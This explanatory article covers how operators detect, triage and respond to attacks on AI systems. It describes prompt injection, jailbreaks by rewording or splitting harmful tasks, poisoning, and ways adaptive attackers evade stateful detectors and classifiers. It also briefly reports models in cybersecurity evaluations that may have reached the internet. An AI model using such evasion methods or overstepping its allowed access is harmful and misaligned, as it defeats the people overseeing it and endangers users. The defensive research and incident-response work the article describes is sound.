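# How defenders respond once an adversarial attack becomes known

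## What changes when an attack is noticed

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system fail. The attacker may craft an input that causes an error, corrupt the system's training data, or write a prompt that gets past its safeguards. Much of the research on such attacks aims to prevent them by building models that withstand whatever an attacker tries. A newer body of work, which borrows heavily from computer security, covers what happens after a defender notices an attack. The defender then has to confirm that the attack is real, limit the harm, repair the system and decide whether to pursue whoever was responsible. The outcome depends on what evidence the attack left and how quickly the system is repaired.

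### Four kinds of attack and the traces they leave

The usual vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of known attacks and defences written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Four kinds of attack recur in the incidents defenders handle.

In an evasion attack, someone crafts an input so that a trained model misjudges it. One commercial security product, for example, checks images of web pages for phishing (fake pages built to steal passwords) and passes doubtful cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 doubtful cases, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple image edits rather than the optimisation methods common in the academic literature. An evasion attack does not change the model, so the weights and training data hold no trace of the attacker. The remaining evidence is the input,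 if the operator keeps inputs, along with the time and the account or address that sent it. An attacker who cannot see inside the model usually has to probe it first. Recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is few by research standards, but a log can still capture them as a series of related requests.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts training data or stored documents so that a model misbehaves later. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift what Gmail's spam filter learned, so that later malicious mail would pass. The evidence of such an attack is in the training records and can survive for as long as the operator keeps them. Evidence can also persist when a chatbot looks up its answers in a document collection, where Vassilev and colleagues report that a single planted document can be enough for an attack. The document stays in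 the collection until somebody removes it, and there may be a record of who added it. The request that triggers the failure may come from an ordinary user who has nothing to do with the attack.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user asks a chatbot for instructions that its developer has trained it to withhold, is refused, then rewords the request and gets them. A jailbreak that works for most questions in a harmful domain, rather than just one, is called universal. A jailbreak leaves a record of the user's prompts and the model's replies, tied to an account. This record is fairly good evidence because defenders can tell from the replies whether the attack worked.

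In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. For example, an email assistant opens a message from a stranger, follows a hidden instruction in it, and forwards private mail to the stranger. NIST's taxonomy calls this *indirect* prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks by the user. An investigator needs the message, the full text in the model's context at the time, and the record of the forwarding. The forwarding is logged under the victim's account, so an operator who bans that account punishes the victim instead of the attacker.

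These traces decay at very different speeds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank nine layers of evidence from the most fleeting to the most stable. Among the most fleeting is the assembled text that the model received, which usually vanishes with the request unless the operator logs it. Document stores last longer but change as people edit them. Model weights and training data are the most stable and often the most informative about poisoning. However, they usually stay with the developer, while the first to notice harm is often a company that rents the model. The ranking comes from a position paper, which does not test its procedure on a body of real investigations. Even so, some evidence exists only if the operator decided to record it before anything went wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents (models that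 act through software tools), recommends logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, covering prompts, retrieved documents and every use of a tool.

### Why defenders plan for response

Computer security went through this change first. Schneier (2014), in *The Future of Incident Response*, calls the 1990s the era of protection, when the industry sold products meant to keep attackers out. By about 2000 it had accepted that it also needed organised detection, and products for responding to incidents followed in the 2010s. He attributes the shift partly to organisations losing control of their own computing environment.

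In machine learning, a series of failed defences put pressure on defenders. Vassilev and colleagues report that one pair of researchers got past ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and that a later team defeated 13 published defences by redesigning its attack for each (an adaptive attack). Theoretical work has also shown that detecting such inputs is about as hard as classifying them correctly, so detection is not an easier solution. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on correctly labelled attack examples, is among the defences that have held up better, but it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

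The same problem arose faster with language models. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) points to advanced defences that outsiders publicly broke within hours of release, and proposes that developers learn to block a jailbreak quickly after seeing a few examples of it. NIST offers compatible advice on system design, which is to assume that a model exposed to malicious users will produce malicious output and to limit the damage that output can do.

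Defenders still need prevention. Peng and colleagues concede that response alone may be inadequate where one harmful answer can directly cause substantial damage. It suits cases in which each failure does little harm, or in which the attacker needs a long series of exchanges that the defender can cut short. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, finds that existing models of incident response do not fit the particular risks of frontier AI, and calls for tested playbooks written for the different companies in the supply chain.

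### Knowing that, knowing how, knowing who

A defender may know that an attack has happened, how it works, or who carried it out. Each kind of knowledge allows different actions, and a defender can know how an attack works without knowing who carried it out, or the reverse.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented incident. A financial advice firm deploys an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. At this point the firm knows little except that something is wrong. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the document store, a prompt injection, a weakness in the checks on transactions, or a model update with no attacker involved. They insist on keeping that last possibility open, because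 a model working exactly as built can also do harm.

Even so, the firm can halt transactions, require a human to approve each one, or take the assistant offline. *SoK* describes an intermediate measure for agents, which is to suspend their tools, withdraw temporary passwords and keep the state of the session for investigators. The firm can take these measures without knowing how the attack works, but every honest customer loses the service too. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft immediately took it offline.

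An operator that knows how the attack works can make a narrower repair. It can delete a document, add an input filter (a rule or separate classifier that examines a request before the main model answers it), or retrain the model without the bad data. But a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong repair. In the invented incident, the firm suspects an entry in its document store, but replaying the entry does not reproduce the behaviour. The model's provider, which can inspect the training data, links the steering to poisoned examples in that data. Deleting the entry and resuming service would therefore have left the problem in place.

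Defenders who know who carried out an attack can also close accounts, warn other providers, sue or call the police. The attacker's identity may also reveal intent, which matters because a security researcher and a fraudster can send the same prompt. But identifying the attacker does not fix the flaw. US federal prosecutors alleged in 2022 that a New Jersey man had worn wigs to get fake driving licences past the face-recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. ID.me had counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, so stopping one man left many other attackers.

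Defenders can discover the attacker and the method in either order. A provider can suspend an account that is plainly extracting forbidden material before anyone understands the prompt it uses, and a filter can block a prompt even if nobody ever identifies its author.

### The exposure window

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) lays out a timeline for software flaws that also applies to AI systems with small changes. It begins when a programmer introduces the flaw. The later events are the first attack, the vendor's discovery of the flaw, public disclosure, the release of antivirus signatures, the release of a patch, and the day the last vulnerable machine is patched. These events do not always come in that order, and in most cases nobody can determine whether the attacker or the vendor found the flaw first.

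Four moments matter most to a defender responding to an attack: first use, detection, first fix and full coverage. The exposure window is the time from an attack's first use until a fix is in force. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can apply one new filter to every request, so the first fix and full coverage nearly coincide. But each copy that someone else has downloaded stays exposed until its owner updates it.

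The date of first use is often the hardest of the four to establish. Bilge and Dumitras searched old download records from 11 million computers for the earliest appearance of files that antivirus software later recognised as malicious. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. The attacks went on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. In a shorter account, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), they advise treating these durations as lower bounds, because attacks may have begun before the records did. The data cover Windows software between 2008 and 2011, so they don't show how long attacks on AI systems go unseen. But they make it plausible that waiting for detection, rather than repair, can take up most of the window.

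The harm depends on the level of danger during the window as well as the window's length. The term "window" goes back to Schneier (2000), in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. A later issue, Crypto-Gram (2001), describes exposure as the area under a graph of danger against time. Danger falls after a fix but never returns to zero. A defender can shrink the area by fixing the problem sooner or by reducing the danger that remains afterwards.

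Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 20 times a day against a hosted chatbot. The operator notices it six days after its first use and has a filter in force two days later, by which time the attack has succeeded 20 × 8 = 160 times. If the operator had noticed it three days sooner and still taken two days to build the filter, the attack would have succeeded 20 × 5 = 100 times, or 60 fewer.

If the dates stay the same but the filter's catch rate rises from 95% to 99%, successful attacks fall from 1 a day to 0.2. The better filter prevents 0.8 successes a day, so it takes 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 days to prevent as many as noticing the attack three days sooner. In general, if the attack succeeds *v* times a day without a filter, noticing it *d* days sooner prevents *v* × *d* successes, and raising the catch rate by *c* prevents *v* × *c* a day. The break-even time is therefore *d* ÷ *c*, here 3 ÷ 0.04 = 75 days,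 and doesn't depend on *v*.

The catch rate also doesn't measure how a filter affects harmless requests, so defenders look at two measures together. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed. If the 20 daily successes come from 25 attempts, it is 80% before the filter and 4% behind the 95% filter. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a detector or filter wrongly flags. Suppose the chatbot receives a million harmless requests a day, and the stricter filter raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The operator would then turn away 1,000 more harmless requests a day to stop 0.8 more attacks. A filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, which is why Peng and colleagues also report refusals of harmless queries.

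The 75-day figure is based on attack volume staying constant after the fix, and there is reason to doubt that it would. Bilge and Dumitras found that the number of attacks exploiting a software flaw rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000 once the flaw became public. If word of the jailbreak spread and attempts rose tenfold after day 8, the better filter would prevent eight successes a day and catch up in seven and a half days. But publishing a software flaw differs from switching on a filter, and volume could just as easily fall if attackers gave up or moved to a new attack that the filter does not catch at all.

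## How defenders find out about an attack

An operator may learn of an attack from its own software within seconds, or from a victim months later. It may also learn of one from a review of stored conversations, a researcher, or someone who watches criminal markets. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a system that combines most of these routes to guard against people using Anthropic's models to help build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

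### Live detectors and rare attacks

Defenders learn of an attack fastest from a detector that reads the conversation as it happens. Anthropic uses language models as classifiers that read both the user's messages and the model's replies and block information needed for a biological weapon. These classifiers work well against attacks that resemble ones their developers already know. In a test before release, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 cases.

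People who can keep trying new ideas are better at getting past classifiers. In a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 participants got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and four of those participants got through all eight. An attack that succeeds raises no alarm, because the classifiers have treated it as harmless.

Live detectors also raise false alarms, and these can easily outnumber the real ones because attacks are rare. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a day, of which 50 are attacks. Its detector has 90% recall, meaning that it flags 90% of attacks, and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each day it produces:

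- 50 × 0.9 = 45 true alerts
- 999,950 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Only 45 of about 1,045 alerts, roughly 4%, are real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, checking them all takes 87 hours of work a day.

Better recall would barely help, because a detector that caught all 50 attacks would still raise 1,000 false alerts, and under 5% of its alerts would be real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alerts and raise the share of real alerts to 31%. An operator is also limited in what it can do automatically when only 4% of alerts are real. Refusing to answer in 1,000 harmless conversations out of a million may be tolerable, but closing 1,000 innocent users' accounts a day to catch 45 attackers probably isn't.

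### Comparing a query with earlier ones

Some attacks are easier to recognise from a series of requests than from a single one. When an attacker probes an image classifier to prepare an evasion attack, each slightly altered picture may look normal, but the series looks odd. Stateful detection looks for such attacks by comparing each request with earlier ones.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector of this kind for image classifiers. It works as follows:

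1. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues train it so that similar-looking images get similar lists, even if someone has rotated or brightened one of them.
2. The detector stores these lists for each account for a limited time. They take less space than the images and expose less of the user's private material.
3. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 stored queries closest to it and averages the 50 distances.
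4. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the query. The operator can then clear the history and ban the account, perhaps after a random delay so that the attacker can't tell which query gave the game away.

Chen and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the classifier's training images if they arrived as queries in random order. They note that a real service may need a lower rate. At 0.1%, an honest user who sent 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Real users may also upload several near-identical photographs, which a random stream of training images would rarely contain.

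Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images, against two existing attacks. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, because the test let the attacker continue with a new account after each detection. One needed 14,720 queries on average and set off the detector 288 times, while the other needed 325,200 queries and set it off 6,377 times, which is about once every 51 queries in both cases. The detector needs 50 queries before it can flag anything, so it caught these attacks almost as soon as it could.

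They then tried to evade their own detector by making each query look less like the last. Attacks disguised with simple image edits still triggered it at least 100 times on average. But adaptive attacks later evaded this detector and several of its successors, according to *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

The 2019 design also keeps a separate history for each account, so an attacker can evade it by spreading queries over many accounts. Later designs, including the one that Wang and colleagues propose, compare each query with those from all accounts. The Wang design detected more than 99% of seven kinds of attack within five queries. But a shared history takes more storage, and it makes harmless queries more likely to resemble one already stored.

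Neither type of history reveals the attack if the attacker prepares the image on a different model and sends only the finished version. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect this and suggest pairing it with a classifier trained to resist such images.

### The price of catching more

A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) worked out limits on how good this trade-off can be in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

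They start with a simplified detector that divides all possible images into cells and flags any query that lands in the same cell as an earlier one. Each harmless image normally has a cell to itself, and a false alarm occurs when one strays into another's cell. The attacker takes a harmless image and sends randomly altered copies of it. Call the false positive rate *f*, and let *e* be the chance that an alteration moves an image from the centre of its cell to a different cell. The original is in its own cell with probability 1 − *f*, and a copy then escapes with probability at least *e*. The detector therefore misses at least *e*(1 − *f*) of the copies, which gives:

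detection rate ≤ 1 − *e*(1 − *f*)

If *e* is 0.4 and *f* is 0.1%, the detector can catch at most 60% of the copies. Raising *f* to 10% produces a hundred times as many false alarms but increases that maximum only to 64%. Halving *e* instead increases it to 80%. In this model, the maximum depends much more on how widely the attacker spreads the copies than on how many false alarms the operator accepts.

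Hooda and colleagues extend the result to detectors that use a distance threshold, like the 2019 one. The ceiling on the detection rate is higher when harmless queries lie far apart and lower when the attacker makes larger alterations. It also depends on how unevenly the encoder stretches distances between images. The false positive rate, *f*, affects it only through the factor 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), which hardly changes at the low rates a real service could accept. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which properties matter than for predicting how many attacks a given detector will catch.

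In their experiments, they ran two later detectors on samples of up to a million images from each of two collections and varied the threshold. Catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker's queries spread out. However, Chen and colleagues found that attacks disguised more heavily in this way needed more queries to succeed, because each query gave less precise information.

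### Misuse spread across conversations

The simplest equivalent for language models is to watch for near-duplicates of requests that a model has already refused, as *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends. Near-duplicates suggest that a user is rewording a request until it works.

An attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions that have little in common. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), using 50 hard biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them correctly when asked directly. When the attacker split up the questions and used a weaker model to combine the replies, the success rate was about 51%. The researchers conclude that a defender has to look across a user's separate conversations.

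*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) uses a checklist to detect attacks spread across several sessions. Experts list the components that someone would need for a particular kind of harm. A language model reads the assistant's replies in each session and ticks off any component that the user has obtained. The ticks accumulate across sessions, and harmless sessions don't remove them. The detector flags the user when enough of a list is complete.

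In a test on 336 cases, a detector that judged each session separately had a recall of 44.6%. The checklist raised this to 75%. Precision, the share of alerts that were real, was about 95% for the checklist and 96% for the session-by-session detector.

That precision would fall sharply in ordinary traffic. Isak and Dressman describe the test set as balanced, and their percentages are consistent with 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, with six false alarms from the checklist. This implies that the checklist wrongly flags about 3.6% of harmless users, though six cases are too few for a precise estimate. If 50 users in a million were attackers, the checklist would produce about 38 true alerts and 36,000 false ones. It also covers only harms that experts have already broken down, and the test included just two, phishing and incendiary devices. The checklist also assumes that the attacker uses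 only one account.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, drop that last assumption and compare requests without using information about who sent them. They train one encoder to place pieces of the same harmful task close together, even when the wording and subject differ. A second encoder, without that training, helps avoid flagging people who merely ask about similar topics. They report recall above 76% with a false positive rate below 0.2%. At a rate of 0.2%, a million harmless requests a day would still produce 2,000 false alerts.

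Detectors like these are slower than a live classifier because they need several pieces of an attack before a pattern appears. By then, the attacker already has some of the answers.

### Reviewing records later

In offline review, the operator examines stored conversations after they have ended. No user is waiting for a reply, so the operator can use larger and slower classifiers. Anthropic uses them to find jailbreaks that people are using, and may also use them to measure how often people discover new ones.

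Offline review can also reduce the number of false alerts from a live detector. In the earlier example, the detector raised 45 true and 1,000 false alerts. If a slower classifier keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 40 true and 10 false alerts remain. About 80% of these are real, and a few analysts could read them all. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. It also doesn't catch the five attacks that the live detector missed, which the operator can find only by reviewing unflagged conversations.

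How long defenders take to discover an attack depends largely on when somebody decides to look. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts from its own cybersecurity evaluations in which its models may have reached the internet. It found incidents that same day and stopped all such evaluations because of them. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the transcripts for at least 12 weeks. No outside attacker was involved, and the models were running without the usual classifiers and monitoring.

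### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. It can reveal a jailbreak before any criminal has used it, which monitoring of real traffic can't do. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) invited researchers to attack classifiers that it had not yet released, and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's safeguards report, from the same month, lists bounties from $1,500 to $26,000, with larger bounties for jailbreaks that work on more questions and draw out better answers.

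The four people who completed the public challenge took about 50 hours on average. At that pace, the top payment comes to $520 an hour. This is good money, but an attacker might be able to sell the same jailbreak for more than the programme pays. Anthropic acknowledges that the programme could become ineffective if universal jailbreaks are worth more elsewhere. It therefore planned to look for black-market sales, track how many people were taking part, and consider raising payments if they were too low.

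The chance of being paid matters as well as the size of the payment. If a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer will accept a report, a $26,000 bounty has an expected value of $13,000 to them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised $25,000 to the first person to get answers to five biological safety questions with a single prompt. Anyone who found a different jailbreak later could get only a smaller, discretionary award. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the programme ongoing and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

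Bounties also help developers test their detectors. Developers cannot directly measure recall on ordinary traffic because they have no list of the attacks that went unnoticed. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the systems that bounty participants attack, where it can check the alerts against known jailbreaks. This test may overestimate recall, since people who expect a reward for reporting a jailbreak have less reason to hide it than criminals do.

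The main gap in these programmes is that they concentrate on universal jailbreaks for a few kinds of weapon, so they attract few reports about prompt injection, fraud or attacks on training data. Both companies also select the participants, so the programmes depend on them choosing the right people.

### Reports from other researchers

Someone outside a bounty programme may have nowhere to send a serious finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for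 a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

They also criticise the confidentiality agreements at the two companies that do have bounties. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing any jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy is necessary while a jailbreak still works, but they object that it has no end date and may prevent a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished rules.

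Google has defended its approach by saying that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and that users can report bad answers inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the first point because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. When they tried the reporting buttons, the "thumbs-down" option sent no acknowledgement, and they found nowhere to explain how a jailbreak worked. The second problem seems serious because a developer needs to know the method to build a fix, and a single bad answer may not reveal it.

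Anthropic has partly addressed the criticism, at least for cyberattacks. In 2026 it opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with hacking, and invited comments on its proposed severity scale. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use the channel without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may tell other affected companies. However, the channel pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the change to government pressure after US officials reportedly forced the suspension of access to Fable 5.

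Both writers have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Some of their evidence comes from their own experience, which may not be typical. But anyone can check which kinds of report a company's published rules exclude. These exclusions lengthen the exposure window if a researcher has found the problem and cannot reach anyone able to fix it.

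### Criminal markets and victims

Threat intelligence means gathering information about attackers from outside one's own systems. Anthropic pays contractors to look for universal jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. They also search for stolen access keys, especially those of approved customers whose conversations bypass the live classifiers, because an attacker with such a key would not need a jailbreak to avoid the classifiers.

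This route can reveal an attack that evades every detector, but only after someone has advertised or discussed it. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a jailbreak would stay private for long, because bounty hunters or people posting in public would probably find the same one. It forecast that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, assuming the company heard about each one soon after it appeared.

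Sometimes defenders first learn of an attack from the harm it causes. In January 2025, a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. The man had reportedly asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues use the case to show how little each question might reveal by itself. A detector strict enough to flag every such question would also flag many hunters and people planning a firework display.

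Victims can also report failures that detectors weren't designed to catch. But they may take months to notice, or never notice, and even those who complain promptly usually describe only the damage.

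## Judging severity and choosing a first response

When a report of an attack arrives, the defender usually can't tell how serious the attack is. Triage means finding out in time to choose a response while the exposure window is still open. The defender reproduces the attack, measures how much it lets attackers do that their existing tools don't, tests how widely it works, and estimates who else knows about it.

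### Reproducing the attack

A jailbreak that worked for the person who reported it may fail for the developer, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a jailbreak works on one attempt in five. A developer who tries it five times has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance of seeing only refusals, and might wrongly close the report. With 20 attempts, that chance falls to about 1%. The developer also has to test the same model version and filters that the reporter faced.

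An answer that gets past the safeguards may still be poor. In its public challenge on chemical weapons, Anthropic counted how many important details each answer contained. On seven of the eight questions, successful jailbreaks produced about 59% to 75% as many details as a model without safeguards. On the other question they produced slightly more. The comparison probably makes jailbreaks look weaker than they are, since participants moved on once they reached the passing score.

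### Measuring gain, breadth and spread

An accurate answer does little extra harm if the attacker could easily have got it elsewhere. To measure how much the model helped the attacker, the defender gives the same task to weaker models and ordinary software and compares the results. If a strong model and a weak one both solve an easy task, the defender still doesn't know how they would compare on a hard one.

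To judge how broadly a technique works, defenders have to try it on tasks that the reporter did not. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes three kinds of jailbreak of the company's cybersecurity filters. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests that are probably harmless but that the company blocks as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help, while a universal one gets a whole class of it.

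The defender also needs to know who has the technique. Searching public forums can partly answer this, but others may find the same technique independently. Defenders can judge that risk partly by measuring how much it costs to find a jailbreak. In July 2026, FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those models was above $14,200. A developer whose model can be jailbroken for $58 should assume that other people already have a jailbreak, even if only one person has reported it.

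### From watching to rebuilding

The mildest response is monitoring, in which the operator leaves the weakness open, logs its use and looks for signs that someone is using it to cause real harm. This suits attacks that add little to what existing tools can do. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes monitoring as one of three ways that Anthropic handles cybersecurity requests to Fable 5, along with allowing and blocking them.

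A filter blocks the attack while leaving most of the service running, but it also blocks some honest users. Restricting features makes more sense when the danger comes from what the model can do with its answers. Kumari's *Explained* reports Microsoft's view that defenders should judge an incident more by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, than by the technique. The same jailbreak might make a chatbot write an offensive paragraph or make an agent hand over a customer database. Microsoft advises companies to limit what agents can do and to require human approval for sensitive tasks. An operator can tighten both controls during an incident.

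Suspending the service stops the attack on that service completely, but every user loses access. Rebuilding a defence takes longest and is necessary when the attack exposes a weakness that adjusting the existing filters won't fix.

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic grouped its options into two tiers by speed. It can often adjust a classifier in 1 to 10 days, while developing a new defence technique or changing the system's architecture takes weeks to months. Computation takes up little of the time in the faster tier. Creating a new classifier from reported examples took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, but putting it into production could take days.

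Four factors determine which response Anthropic chooses and how soon:

- whether the jailbreak is publicly known
- how well it preserves the model's abilities, and how many questions it works on
- the resources that each response would need
- the effect on legitimate users

The first two factors concern the attack, and the other two concern the response. A moderate jailbreak may therefore take more work to address than a severe one, if a simple filter stops the severe one but the moderate one requires an extensive rebuild.

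Suspending the service is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the probability that the jailbreak is severe, *H* is the daily harm a severe jailbreak would cause if the service stayed up, and *B* is the daily cost of suspension. This means *p* must be above *B* ÷ *H*. If suspension costs $5 million a day and a severe jailbreak would cause $100 million of harm a day, the threshold is 5%.

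An operator who puts the probability at 10% should then suspend the service. If two days of testing lower the estimate to 1%, the operator should restore it. If a quick filter stops 90% of the attacks, suspension prevents only the remaining $10 million a day, and the threshold rises to 50%. These calculations depend heavily on *H*, which is very hard to estimate for rare disasters. If the possible harm is large enough, even a tiny probability will justify switching the service off for a while.

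### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies commonly grade the severity of flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues for an equivalent in AI. If developers can never eliminate jailbreaks, they need a standard measure of severity to decide which to deal with first.

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of one, covering only cybersecurity. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, numbered from CJS-0, for a finding that is merely informational, to CJS-4, for a critical one. The three levels between them are low, medium and high. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

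1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if an attacker needs expertise to pick out the good answers from the bad.
2. Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
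3. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may then use their judgement to raise but not to lower. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other unfixed jailbreaks that makes the total risk much worse.

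If a jailbreak's capability gain is 0, the assessor rates it CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021 and every security scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is 0 and the rating is CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to find or use. Anthropic also imagines the same discovery in December 2021, when it assumes that no other tool could have made it. The earlier jailbreak is more severe because an attacker had no alternative, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

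When severity is measured against what attackers can already get from other tools, a jailbreak of a well-guarded model scores lower if another company's poorly guarded model gives the same dangerous help. This is reasonable for triage, since closing one of two open routes prevents less harm than closing the only one. But it could also let every developer score its own jailbreaks as low-severity because the others have not fixed theirs.

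### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own framework. It keeps the basic approach of Anthropic's framework and, like that one, covers only cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two as strikingly similar, though the outlet could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the new one.

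| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain, up to 4 | Capability gain, 0 to 3 |
| Range of tasks | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope, 0 to 3 |
| Ease of use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment, 0 to 3 |
| Ease of finding it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery, 0 to 3 |
| Combining the scores | Add all four, unless gain is 0 | Combine a severity score and a likelihood score, within limits set by gain |
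| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The main change is that the Forum separates severity, which covers gain and scope, from likelihood, which covers deployment and discovery. It also gives capability gain a larger role. A gain of 0 ends the scoring in Anthropic's draft, while in the Forum's version gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so an attack cannot get a high rating just because it is easy to find and use.

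According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak gets the maximum gain score of 3 when the jailbroken model can attack about as well as one with no safeguards. A score of 0 means no improvement on existing tools. These definitions could conflict for a weak model. A jailbreak might remove every safeguard, which would suggest a 3, and still give attackers nothing new, which would suggest a 0. The 0 fits the purpose of the scale better.

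The Forum adds that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still be harmful, and that the developer should handle it through ordinary policies and security ratings. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari mentions a rule that judgement may only raise a rating. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic wrote its draft scale after losing the use of its best public model for almost three weeks. It had released that model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the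 most skilled people.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The method took little effort; the prompt was only a few words long, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*.

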